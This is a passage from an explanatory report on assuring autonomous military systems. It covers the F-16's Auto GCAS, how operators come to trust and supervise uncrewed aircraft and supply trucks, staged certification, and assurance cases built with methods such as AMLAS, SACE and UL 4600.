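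A better solution is for the truck to estimate the grip as it drives, but then the guarantee depends on that estimate. If the truck can't do this, somebody has to tell it about the ice or keep it at the base. That person is probably the operator, who needs to know that the guarantee of no collisions assumes 5 metres per second squared, but doesn't need to understand the neural network.

### The F-16 that recovers by itself

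The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects aircraft from their pilots' mistakes. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot could not respond to the recorded voice warnings or to his instructor, who was shouting at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

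Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery, using its position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's Air Force account, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system acts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It always makes the same recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a 5-g pull, and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it or switch it off. In the terms used above, the pilot is the unverified main controller and the 5-g pull is the fallback.

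The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the system also saved an F-22 pilot in June 2020.

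These figures come from organisations with an interest in the system, but they don't depend on subtle statistics, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. Other air forces and services are adopting the system. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reported on 2 December that Israel's F-16s would soon have it, and Aviation Week reports similar plans for two of the US Navy's jets.

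### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots did not want the system at first. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by the Australasian air safety investigators' society (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" to it, although development had begun by 1983. An aircraft that takes control from its pilot near the ground could kill the pilot if it acts wrongly, or ruin an attack if it acts too soon. Pilots could also switch the system off. If a fifth of them did, a system able to prevent 98% of these crashes would prevent only about 78%.

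In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about what had changed their minds. The most important factor was that the system almost never acted when they didn't want it to. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" second and "avoid collision" third.

To meet the second aim, the designers had to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. Test pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers measured the comfort limit in time, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. If pilots would resent any recovery that began more than, say, 1.5 seconds before the last possible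 moment, the system has a 1.5-second window in which to act. The designers called this window the *nuisance budget*.

The pilots mentioned three other reasons. They had seen the system work reliably in tests. They could tell when it was about to act, because two arrowheads on the display in front of them moved together as the danger increased. The recovery also felt familiar, because it was the one they had learned in training.

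This was a small study of experts who had flown with the system for longer than most pilots ever would, and it relied on their self-reported trust. Later research studied ordinary squadrons. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer project. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, the whole sample for 2015 to 2018 was about 500 F-16 pilots.

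The arrowheads and the familiar pull-up let the test pilots predict when the system would act and what it would do, which is the kind of understanding that matters to an operator. None of the reasons the pilots gave requires knowledge of the algorithm. The safety mechanism they needed to understand does one thing and is much easier to understand than a neural network that drives a truck.

Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close the aircraft is to the ground. Auto GCAS is designed for pilots who fly as they did before they had it. If they start to use it routinely in low-level attacks, they will depend on it far more often than its designers intended.

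### Rules that nobody can write down

Auto GCAS's task is unusually easy to automate. "Don't hit the ground" is a precise rule, the ground doesn't move, and the system finds it on a map without needing to recognise anything. Pulling up is also nearly always safer than continuing.

By contrast, engineers can't prove that a weapon will fire only at enemy forces. They can prove that it fires only inside a given area, only after somebody authorises the shot, and only at objects that its software classifies as hostile, but not that the classification is right, because nobody can define "enemy aircraft" as a formula over radar signals or pixels. A monitor that let Patriot fire only at objects classified as missiles would have allowed the shot at the British Tornado.

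A truck's monitor has a milder version of the problem. Its braking rule is precise but applies to obstacles, which a detector must first find in the cameras' pixels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that perception errors pass into the description of the world that the checked part of the system uses. If the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the monitor will apply its rule correctly to a description that omits the pedestrian, and will classify the road as safe.

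Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the monitor its own sensor. A monitor that uses radar to stop the truck for any solid object in its path doesn't have to classify the object, so it would have been less affected by the changing classifications in the Tempe crash. But it would also stop for harmless objects, such as a large cardboard box. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report how uncertain its results are, and report "unknown" when it is outside the conditions it was designed for, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. Reporting "unknown" helps only if the software can detect when it is outside those conditions.

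They also consider it impractical, for now, to formally verify the large models that developers are putting into vehicles directly, because the models are so big and nobody can specify everything they should do. They would use proofs for the smaller parts and the connections between them, and a runtime monitor with a verified fallback for the whole. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some, and should not be the only reason to trust the system.

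### Interventions that surprise the operator

A correct intervention can cause an accident if people don't expect it. Suppose the truck is leading a convoy when its monitor detects a boulder and brakes hard. The truck avoids the boulder, but the driver behind may hit the truck. An operator who sees no reason for the stop may also override the monitor and drive on.

It can also be unclear who has control after a monitor intervenes. Some monitors return control as soon as the vehicle is safe, while others keep it until a release condition is met. An operator who doesn't know which kind the truck has might wait for it to move when it needs their input, or steer just as it starts moving by itself. The Patriot shootdown of the F-18 involved a similar mistake, because the tactical director didn't have in mind that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

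Designers who find these conflicts hard to resolve may remove the protection. Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking partly because nobody had decided which system's commands should take priority. The truck's designers could show its operator how close the monitor is to intervening and what it will do, as the arrowheads do for pilots. In many cases, a bar that shrinks as the stopping distance approaches the distance to the obstacle would be enough.

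### Safe but useless

Engineers can always make a safety proof easier by restricting what the machine may do, but the more they restrict it, the less work it does. In the extreme case, a truck that never leaves the base satisfies every rule about collisions but does no work. A milder example is a monitor that assumes ice even in July and so restricts the truck unnecessarily.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mostly check for collisions and for leaving the road, and proposes also checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task. Suppose the truck has fuel for 30 kilometres and a 20-kilometre route, and the planner proposes a detour that adds 15 kilometres. If the detour is free of obstacles, an ordinary monitor would accept it, even though the truck would run out of fuel 5 kilometres short of the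 second base. A monitor that also tracked fuel would reject the detour.

Even with that monitor, people have to decide how much risk to accept. If the soldiers at the second base are out of water, their commander may prefer a truck that drives faster with a smaller safety margin. The truck's usual fallback is to stop, which may be the most dangerous thing it can do under fire. The designers could add a second fallback for ambushes, such as driving on to the nearest shelter, but the truck would then need to recognise an ambush, and nobody knows how to write a rule for that either. The operator may be able to recognise one, but needs to know what the truck will do by default and how to override it.

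## What do operators learn from training and staged use?

The truck's operator can read in a manual that the truck stops by default and that a switch overrides the stop, but recognising when to use the switch takes practice. Many people who work with autonomous systems think trust takes practice too, and that operators come to know a machine as they would a colleague, by working with it until they can tell what it will do.

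The US Air Force is relying on this for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July, according to Defense News (2026). Kendall favours starting with simulators, where pilots sit in cockpits and fight a battle together, because they can run far more trials there than in the air. Exercises such as Red Flag, the service's main air combat exercise, would follow.

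### How practice teaches

At each fork, the operator expects the truck to do something, sees what it does, finds out whether that was right, and adjusts the expectation for next time. The third step is easy to miss. If the truck detours past the quarry and nobody tells the operator that the main road was dry, the operator learns nothing about the truck's trouble with new asphalt. An operator who takes the controls whenever they feel uneasy also misses this step, because they never find out whether the truck would have coped. In a simulator, the instructor can let the truck carry on and show what would have happened.

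A good debrief can supply missing feedback after real trips. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Cantwell (2026) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, doesn't think the usual engineers' analysis will work for squadrons. Jensen wants tools that show in "pilot language" what the aircraft did and why. Pilots will learn the wrong lesson if the tools' explanations aren't accurate.

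Operators also need practice in varied conditions, because fifty trips on clear days don't show them how a system handles fog. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, varied the quality of the machine's advice rather than conditions such as weather. They had 28 people direct four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones that might send a drone through smoke. Participants didn't know about the switches. They could update a trust rating at any time, and when they reported high trust, they behaved more trustingly. So trust can be tracked while people work, although agreement between ratings and behaviour doesn't prove that either matched the quality of the advice.

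The five participants who had operated real drones did no better than those who had not. Such a small group is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with operators learning mostly about a particular machine rather than about machines in general.

### Meeting failures on purpose

An operator who practises with a dependable machine will mainly see it succeed, which encourages complacency. Instructors can counter this by including failures in the training. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with the help of fault-diagnosis software. All of them knew the software could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Later, that half checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

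Encountering failures therefore reduced complacency, while a warning alone did not. It didn't eliminate complacency, though. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis during the test, and they tended to be people who had checked little. The experiment was small and done in a laboratory, so it can't show how long the effect would last over months of uneventful supply runs.

A driving study suggests that operators might forget limitations they learned about in training but never encountered in use. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems had 51 people drive a simulator three times over six weeks with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Some drivers had read a correct description of the system, while others had read one that left out its limitations. With experience, the groups' understanding converged towards the correct description. But drivers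 who had read about a limitation and never encountered it tended to forget it. This is an argument for having the truck's operator repeat the important failures in a simulator every few months.

Planted failures can also mislead operators about how often the truck fails. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 tasks, but a training day includes five planted failures in 50 tasks. An operator who took that day as typical would think the truck fails 100 times more often than it does, and might start overriding it needlessly. Instructors should tell operators the real rate and use the planted cases to teach what a failure looks like.

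### Measuring pilots' trust

The Air Force panel on which Jensen spoke described the basis of trust as "sets and reps", meaning that pilots repeatedly watch the aircraft do what it should in different scenarios. Early on, pilots asked for as much information and control as possible. As their confidence grew, mostly in simulators, they wanted less. They may have learned which information matters or become complacent, and only a test with planted failures could distinguish the two.

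DARPA tried to measure such changes directly in Air Combat Evolution, its programme to develop AI for dogfights. From 2021, researchers at the University of Iowa put pilots in an L-29 jet trainer and gave them a battle-management task while software determined the aircraft's manoeuvres. Sensors recorded where the pilots looked. A pilot who kept glancing outside to check on the aircraft presumably trusted it less than one who concentrated on the task. This method catches moment-to-moment changes better than a questionnaire, but it has the same weakness. It measures how much pilots trust the software, and more trust is good only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

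The programme's AI later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off but never needed to. This is good evidence about the AI's flying under those test conditions but much weaker evidence about the pilots' judgement, since they had nothing to correct.

The X-62A has also helped teach people how an agent works. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a project in which students at the Air Force Test Pilot School helped design, test and evaluate AI agents. People who have helped build an agent know much more about its process than those who have only watched it perform, but few squadron pilots will get the chance to build one.

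### Correct but unexpected

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, doubts that repetition is enough. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) compares operating one to handling a dog. The first time the autonomy software controlled a CCA in live flight, it had to hold a given altitude and airspeed inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent it onto a planned heading to avoid risking a mid-air collision.

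With conventional aircraft, crews treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. Search argues that this habit would waste an AI agent, because the Air Force is paying for solutions the operator would not have thought of. It calls for a manual for supervising agents that applies across aircraft and teaches operators to judge unexpected behaviour on its merits. Without one, it warns, operators in combat will "throw out anything they don't understand".

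Whether an operator should let a surprising action continue depends on what is at stake. Let *q* be the chance that the action is right, *b* the benefit if it is, and *h* the harm if it isn't. If overriding is safe and gains nothing, the operator should let the action continue only when

*q* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

*q* needs to be above 50% when the harm equals the benefit, and above 99% when the harm is 100 times greater, as it could be with a collision. Search was therefore right to override a turn that might have caused a collision, even if most such turns would have been harmless. The formula also supports Search's view that operators need probabilities measured in advance, because nobody can estimate *q* from scratch in a few seconds.

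The Air Force panel raised another problem with surprises. Every crew in a large formation has to trust the uncrewed aircraft to stay in their assigned airspace, including crews who have never worked with them. The two positions are compatible if the uncrewed aircraft are free to choose their tactics but not their separation from other aircraft.

### When an update breaks what the operator learned

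Unlike a colleague, who rarely changes overnight, software can be different the next day. Jensen wants crews to fly, criticise the software, and have an improved version the next day. After a flight in an AI-controlled F-16, Kendall said its testers collected data in the air, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight.

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that making an AI system more accurate can worsen the combined performance of the system and its user. Online workers learned over repeated rounds when to accept the system's recommendation and when to do the work themselves. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. Team performance fell when the new version made errors in cases the old one had got right, because workers kept accepting recommendations in those cases, as experience had taught them to.

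Suppose the truck reaches 1,000 forks, 100 of them in low sun. Its operator has learned to check every low-sun fork and no others.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at 100 low-sun forks | 60 | 10 |
| Errors at 900 other forks | 0 | 20 |
| Total errors by the truck | 60 | 30 |
| Errors the operator doesn't catch | 0 | 20 |

The update halves the truck's errors, yet 20 errors now get through where none did before. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility* score:

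compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

The old version was right at 940 forks. If the new version is right at 920 of those, its compatibility is 98%. Even with that high score, it is wrong at 20 forks where the operator has stopped checking.

Developers can train a new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make. Bansal and colleagues found that this can make updates more compatible but somewhat less accurate. Developers could also replay a fixed set of recorded scenes through both versions and show operators the scenes that the new version handles worse. In this example there are 20, which an operator could watch in a few minutes.

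The CCA's design separates flight software from mission software, so developers can change how the aircraft carries out a mission without touching the code that keeps it flying safely. This is sensible for safety, but most of what pilots learn about the aircraft's tactics concerns the mission software, which will change most often.

### Permission task by task

If operators learn about a machine one task at a time, officials could also approve it that way. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends *task-based certification*, in which officials approve a system for a few tasks and add more as it improves, much as they would with a trainee. Testers break a mission into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each, and set measures such as accuracy, time and safety. Officials might first certify the truck to follow the main road by day, then by night, and later to pass roadworks.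 If it doesn't perform well enough at roadworks, they withhold that certificate but can still allow its use elsewhere.

Approving an autonomous truck task by task, rather than giving a single verdict, shows operators what it is and isn't approved to do. The Department of Defense expects this to help people match their trust to specific tasks. The department also lists drawbacks: good scenarios take a lot of time and money, some judgements are subjective, and the method assumes that the system will keep improving. Another problem is that tasks interact, as components do, so a truck that can drive at night and can pass roadworks may still fail at roadworks at night.

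Jensen's unit treats the mission software like a student pilot, who must master holding position and avoiding traffic before learning tactics. According to Trimble in *Debrief*, AI agents learning to fly the F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida follow a syllabus that closely resembles the one for human students.

### Can a machine take a human's test?

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour before allowing them to drive almost anywhere. For everything the test leaves out, the examiner relies on long experience of people. That experience may not apply to a machine, which could pass every item on the same test and then stop suddenly beside a red tarpaulin.

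Search gives an example from military aviation. A pilot with 20 years of experience in close air support (attacking targets near friendly troops) might struggle to switch to bombing missions in a stealth aircraft. An agent trained for close air support inside a rectangular area might find that switch easier than providing close air support in an area of a different shape. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot hardly notices, but the agent may cut across the corner. An examiner who had only tested people would not think to test for this.

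The objection rules out copying a human syllabus and assuming that a machine that passes can also do what wasn't tested. The Department of Defense makes the related point that using human standards as benchmarks assumes they are relevant to the machine. But officials can grant permission task by task if they define the tasks by what is difficult for the machine. Search proposes sorting tasks by features such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release, and comparing the inputs expected on the day of use with those in training. Simulators could then map where the agent is reliable. The map would be only as good as the simulated sensor data, and a bug in the latest update could make it wrong.

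### From approval to independence

Certification settles which tasks the truck may do. Somebody must also decide how closely a person watches each one. A cautious path would start with the operator approving every action, move to supervision, and end with the truck acting alone:

| Stage | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Operator approves each action | Dangerous proposals are rare across varied conditions, judged by people who chose their own answer first |
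| Operator supervises and can intervene | Operators notice planted failures and take over in time, at the workload they will really have |
| Truck acts alone | Before this stage starts: the truck and its fallback are safe enough without any rescue by the operator. Afterwards: regular checks, and a return to supervision after a major update or a move to new terrain |

The rule of three shows how much harder the last step is. Suppose the truck makes 3,000 proposals without a dangerous one, so the rate of dangerous proposals is probably no higher than one in 1,000. In a simulator, operators catch all of 60 planted failures, so they probably miss no more than 5%. Together, these results suggest that dangerous actions get through at most about once in 20,000 times:

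1/1,000 × 5% = 1/20,000

Without the operator, the truck itself has to achieve a failure rate of one in 20,000, and demonstrating that takes 60,000 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. The 3,000 figure is optimistic, because operators who expect planted failures in a simulator are probably more alert than they will be on the road.

The right stage can also depend on the operator. Search estimates that one person could manage perhaps hundreds of aircraft on fixed patrols, but a fighter pilot racing towards an enemy may be able to give only one instruction every five minutes. An aircraft that needs frequent approval is effectively unsupervised in that situation, so Search would count the task as more difficult for the agent.

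The Air Force is moving through stages of this kind. In February 2026 an F-22 flew with a stand-in drone (*Coming Soon*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). By October an F-22 pilot was giving high-level directives to an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The service also planned to bring its CCAs into a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

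Its VENOM programme, which puts AI agents in control of modified F-16s, is equally gradual. Pilots first flew the jets in June 2026 to check that the new equipment was safe, and agents took control only afterwards, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Smith (2026) explains in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that a test pilot stays aboard and can switch between human and AI control.

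In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argues that starting with narrow uses lets people check the AI's work, because they still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. Checking becomes harder as the tasks get harder, which is when the agents become most useful.

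Staged use also needs rules for when to return a task to supervision. Kendall worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to abandon CCAs. If officials agree beforehand which failures return a task to supervision, poor results at one Red Flag exercise need not end the whole programme.

### Keeping people's knowledge up to date

Somebody has to run this training and keep track of the changes. In September, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort alone is a risky goal, because Patriot battery crews were also comfortable with their system.

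The US Army has created a robotics technician job to do part of this work. The first ten technicians graduated in October 2026 after a 19-week course in which they wrote code, built AI skills and used ground robots, drones and sensors. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* that they will advise commanders at brigade level and above, where the Army had found a gap in understanding of how to use robots in operations. One graduate said the course assumes that the technology will evolve.

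Such a technician could tell a commander that last week's update changed how the truck handles shadows, which a manual printed before the update would not cover. It is too early to know whether units with a technician use their machines better. An adviser at brigade level is also some distance from the person watching the truck, so the Army will need a way to pass the adviser's warnings to that person.

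### Rare failures and new tricks

An operator who supervises 20 tasks a day for 200 days a year sees 4,000 tasks. If a failure has probability *p* per task, the operator's chance of seeing it at least once that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, this is 98%, so nearly every operator will learn about it within a year. For one that happens once in 100,000 tasks, it is 4%, and most operators could work with the truck for a decade without seeing the failure, even if it is fatal.

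Operators can partly solve this problem by pooling what they see. Among 100 operators, about four will encounter the rarer failure each year, and if they report it, the others can practise handling it in a simulator. More flying also exposes more unusual behaviour. Small Wars Journal notes that six VENOM aircraft on repeated sorties should encounter far more of it than a single experimental aircraft. Instructors still can't include a failure in training if nobody has encountered it yet.

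Operators' past experience is a poorer guide against an enemy, who chooses the conditions and will probably save the best tricks for a real war. Kendall reports that in simulations, crews with CCAs are heavily beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters, but the Air Force built the simulated opponents from what it knows. Kendall says that China is working on similar aircraft and that air battles could soon pit CCAs against each other. How well the United States understands China's systems, tactics and vulnerabilities will then depend significantly on intelligence. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports a similar concern among experts about enemy AI agents that are fast, reckless and under less human oversight. Teams that play the enemy in exercises can invent new tricks, which should help operators get used to being deceived.

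Experience can still help an operator notice that something has changed. Suppose the truck normally makes one puzzling detour in 20 working days. If the detours are independent, the chance of two in a given morning is about one in 3,200. A newcomer who saw two might assume that the truck always drives this way, but an operator who knew how rare they were would have good reason to stop the truck and report a possible attack before anyone had worked out what the enemy did.

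## How does an assurance case bring the evidence together?

When an operator reports two puzzling detours in one morning, somebody has to decide whether the truck is still fit to send out. Testers have the braking results, instructors have the training records, and the truck's monitor has a log that may not have been read. An *assurance case* combines such evidence in one written argument that the truck is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a *safety case* if it covers only safety.

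### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Suppose engineers *claim* that the truck stops in time for people on the road. Their *evidence* is 300 test runs in which the truck stopped for a dummy every time. Their *argument* is that the evidence supports the claim because the dummy looks like a person to the cameras and the test road resembles the supply route. Test reports often leave out the argument, so readers can't challenge it.

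The engineers also list their *assumptions*, for example that mechanics service the brakes every month, and their doubts, which specialists call *defeaters*. A doubt can concern the claim itself, for example because the truck once failed to stop for a soldier in camouflage. It can also concern the argument. If all 300 runs took place in daylight, the results are correct but are little evidence of how the truck drives at night. The engineers can answer that doubt with night tests or narrow the claim to daylight. Otherwise they should record it as unresolved where the approving official will see it.

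A full case can contain hundreds of claims, each supported by smaller ones. Engineers often draw it as a tree of boxes and arrows, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation.

### Turning "trust" into claims that people can test

Tate argues that designers can't build trust into a machine, and recommends assurance cases instead. He objects that nobody can test words like "trust" and "transparency" until somebody specifies who needs to be convinced, of what, and how firmly. For example, "operators need transparency" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether trained operators who see the planned route will stop at least 95% of wrong turns in time.

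This also gives each test a purpose, which is to supply evidence that an argument lacks. An explanation display belongs in the case only if it improves operators' reliance on the truck or gives someone better grounds for confidence in a claim. Tate adds that each stage of a programme needs its own case, because the evidence for letting the truck onto a test range isn't enough to justify sending it to war.

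The Department of Defense recommends assurance case arguments too in its guidebook, but describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. Engineers may therefore find claims about brakes easier to write than claims about operators. Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed a claims-based framework for the department, which they hope will let it field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

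Different people need different arguments, even about the same truck:

| Person | Decision | What the argument has to establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Leave the truck alone or stop it? | Where the truck goes wrong, and what to do then | Practice with planted failures; a short list of known weaknesses |
| Commander | Send it on this mission? | The risk is acceptable on this route, with these operators | Trials in similar conditions; current training records; open doubts |
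| Regulator | Permit its use at all? | The truck meets the rules and stays within the risk limits | Traceable test results; independent review |

The operator has no time to read a long case, and would get more from one page on low sun and new asphalt. The commander needs to see the unresolved doubts, because some will matter only on certain routes. Tate expects a body that protects the public to tolerate less risk of injury, so a regulator may also want stronger evidence than a manufacturer does.

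Some claims may have no obvious owner. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how the Royal Navy divides the work. Equipment authorities defend the safety case that a machine is "safe to operate", training authorities prepare people to "operate safely", and the commanding officer is responsible for the two together. Similarly, on British roads the car has a certificate and the driver has a licence. But on an autonomous ship, software does part of the sailor's job, and a training authority that knows how to teach sailors has no expertise in checking a model's training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", which they were still checking through interviews when they wrote.

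### A wrong turn at the quarry

In the following fragment of an assurance case, the claim is that the supply truck's operator will notice and correct a wrong route in time.

The engineers have to define "in time" in seconds. If the edge of the quarry track has started to crumble 900 metres past the fork, the truck will reach it in 60 seconds at 15 metres per second. The engineers allow 25 seconds for the operator to notice the wrong turn, 15 to be sure that it is wrong, and 5 for the stop command to reach the truck and the brakes to halt it. That totals 45 seconds, leaving 15 to spare.

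"Correct" needs a definition too. If it means taking over the steering, the claim probably fails. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking control of an autonomous car. Added to the first 40 seconds, that makes 75, and the truck would already have reached the crumbling edge. Those drivers sat in the car, so a remote operator might need more or less time. The engineers therefore define "correct" as stopping the truck first and choosing a new route afterwards.

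The claim then rests on five smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows where the truck really is and where it plans to go | Accreditation of the satellite receiver; tests of the map and of display delay | Quarry walls may block the satellite signal |
| Operators notice a wrong turn within 25 seconds | Interface trials with planted wrong turns, at normal workload | Operators in a trial expect something to go wrong |
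| Within another 15 seconds, they correctly judge that it is wrong | The same trials, with some unusual but correct detours mixed in; training records | A record of attendance doesn't prove skill |
| The truck halts within 5 seconds of a stop command | Brake and radio tests; monitor logs from earlier stops | The radio link is weak in the valley |
| Every wrong turn leaves at least 60 seconds before danger | A survey of each fork; monitor logs showing that the truck keeps to its speed limit | Heavy rain could damage the track closer to the fork |

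The case also assumes that each operator supervises one truck. If an operator supervises five, the trial results no longer apply.

The accredited component appears only in the first row, as one of three pieces of evidence for one of five sub-claims. Suppose officials accredited the receiver as accurate to within five metres under open sky. A quarry has high walls, so the accreditation may not apply where the operator most needs an accurate position. If the signal drops and the screen keeps showing the truck on the main road, the operator will see nothing wrong, so the fast reactions they showed in the trials won't help. The engineers could test the receiver in the quarry, add a wheel sensor that tracks the truck's position without satellites, or remove that fork from the approved routes.

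Writing out the sub-claims also shows a problem with the second and third rows. If operators meet each time limit in 95% of cases, they could miss at least one limit in up to 10% of cases. Testers should therefore time the whole sequence. By the rule of three, showing that operators miss the overall limit no more than 5% of the time requires 60 planted wrong turns, all stopped in time.

The correct detours in the trial matter because an operator who stops the truck at every surprise would score perfectly on the wrong turns.

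### Methods for learning and autonomous systems

Engineers can base the structure of each case on templates that researchers at the University of York have published for two levels of the problem.

The first covers a single component that uses machine learning, such as the truck's detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: defining the component's role in safety, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the system. Engineers write part of the argument at each stage.

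Setting the requirements means translating a safety need into something a model's developers can measure. In one of AMLAS's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. The model draws a box around each person, so part of this requirement becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits the whole person. Whether that rule is strict enough depends on the rest of the car. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements passed down to the component are correct, and the case for the whole system has to justify them. Even a perfect AMLAS case for the detector would therefore not cover the planner that fails after three missed frames.

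SACE covers the whole system. Its eight stages run from defining where the system will operate to verifying that it is safe there. Its main argument has two branches, one for operation inside the defined conditions and one for operation outside them. The second branch is needed because machines leave those conditions by accident. In one example, engineers approve a farm robot for rain but not snow, and on a cold day the rain gradually turns to sleet and then snow. The engineers have to show that the robot will recognise the change early enough and respond sensibly.

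A machine may have to detect the boundary indirectly. SACE describes a car that is approved for rain up to a certain intensity and judges that intensity by whether its automatic wipers have reached their fastest setting. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit.

SACE's long note on handing control to people covers reaction time, monitoring, fading skills, unsafe overrides and confusion over who is in charge. An engineer could use it as a checklist of doubts for the quarry fragment. But SACE covers only work done before the system enters service and doesn't deal with the extra problems of several machines working together, as in a convoy.

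The third method is an American standard, UL 4600. Its current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets requirements for building and evaluating a safety argument for self-driving vehicles. The argument should extend beyond the vehicle itself to any infrastructure and support services that the vehicle's safety depends on. Each clause has prompts that range from mandatory items to known pitfalls, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

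UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle, and explicitly excludes drivers' vigilance and their ability to take control. It would suit a truck that drives through the valley unsupervised. The army would need another method for the wrong turn at the quarry, where safety depends on somebody watching a screen.

Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, write that safety assurance often concentrates on technical criteria such as overall performance and neglects the people and organisations around the machine. The technical side of assurance also has gaps. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, think that combining several extensions to conventional methods may go some way towards matching the standard of assurance for conventional safety-critical systems.

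### Withdrawing a claim

An assurance case that is sound when an official signs it can be wrong a month later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that evidence about one configuration can't be assumed valid after a material change.

UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, which link the case to what happens in service. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. The time between a wrong turn and the operator's stop command is one example, because the claim fails if that time is too long. How smoothly the truck corners is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

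*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the whole assurance case to the running system. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. One kind of monitor would check assumptions about the robot's sensors and controls, and another would track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption broke, or a score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

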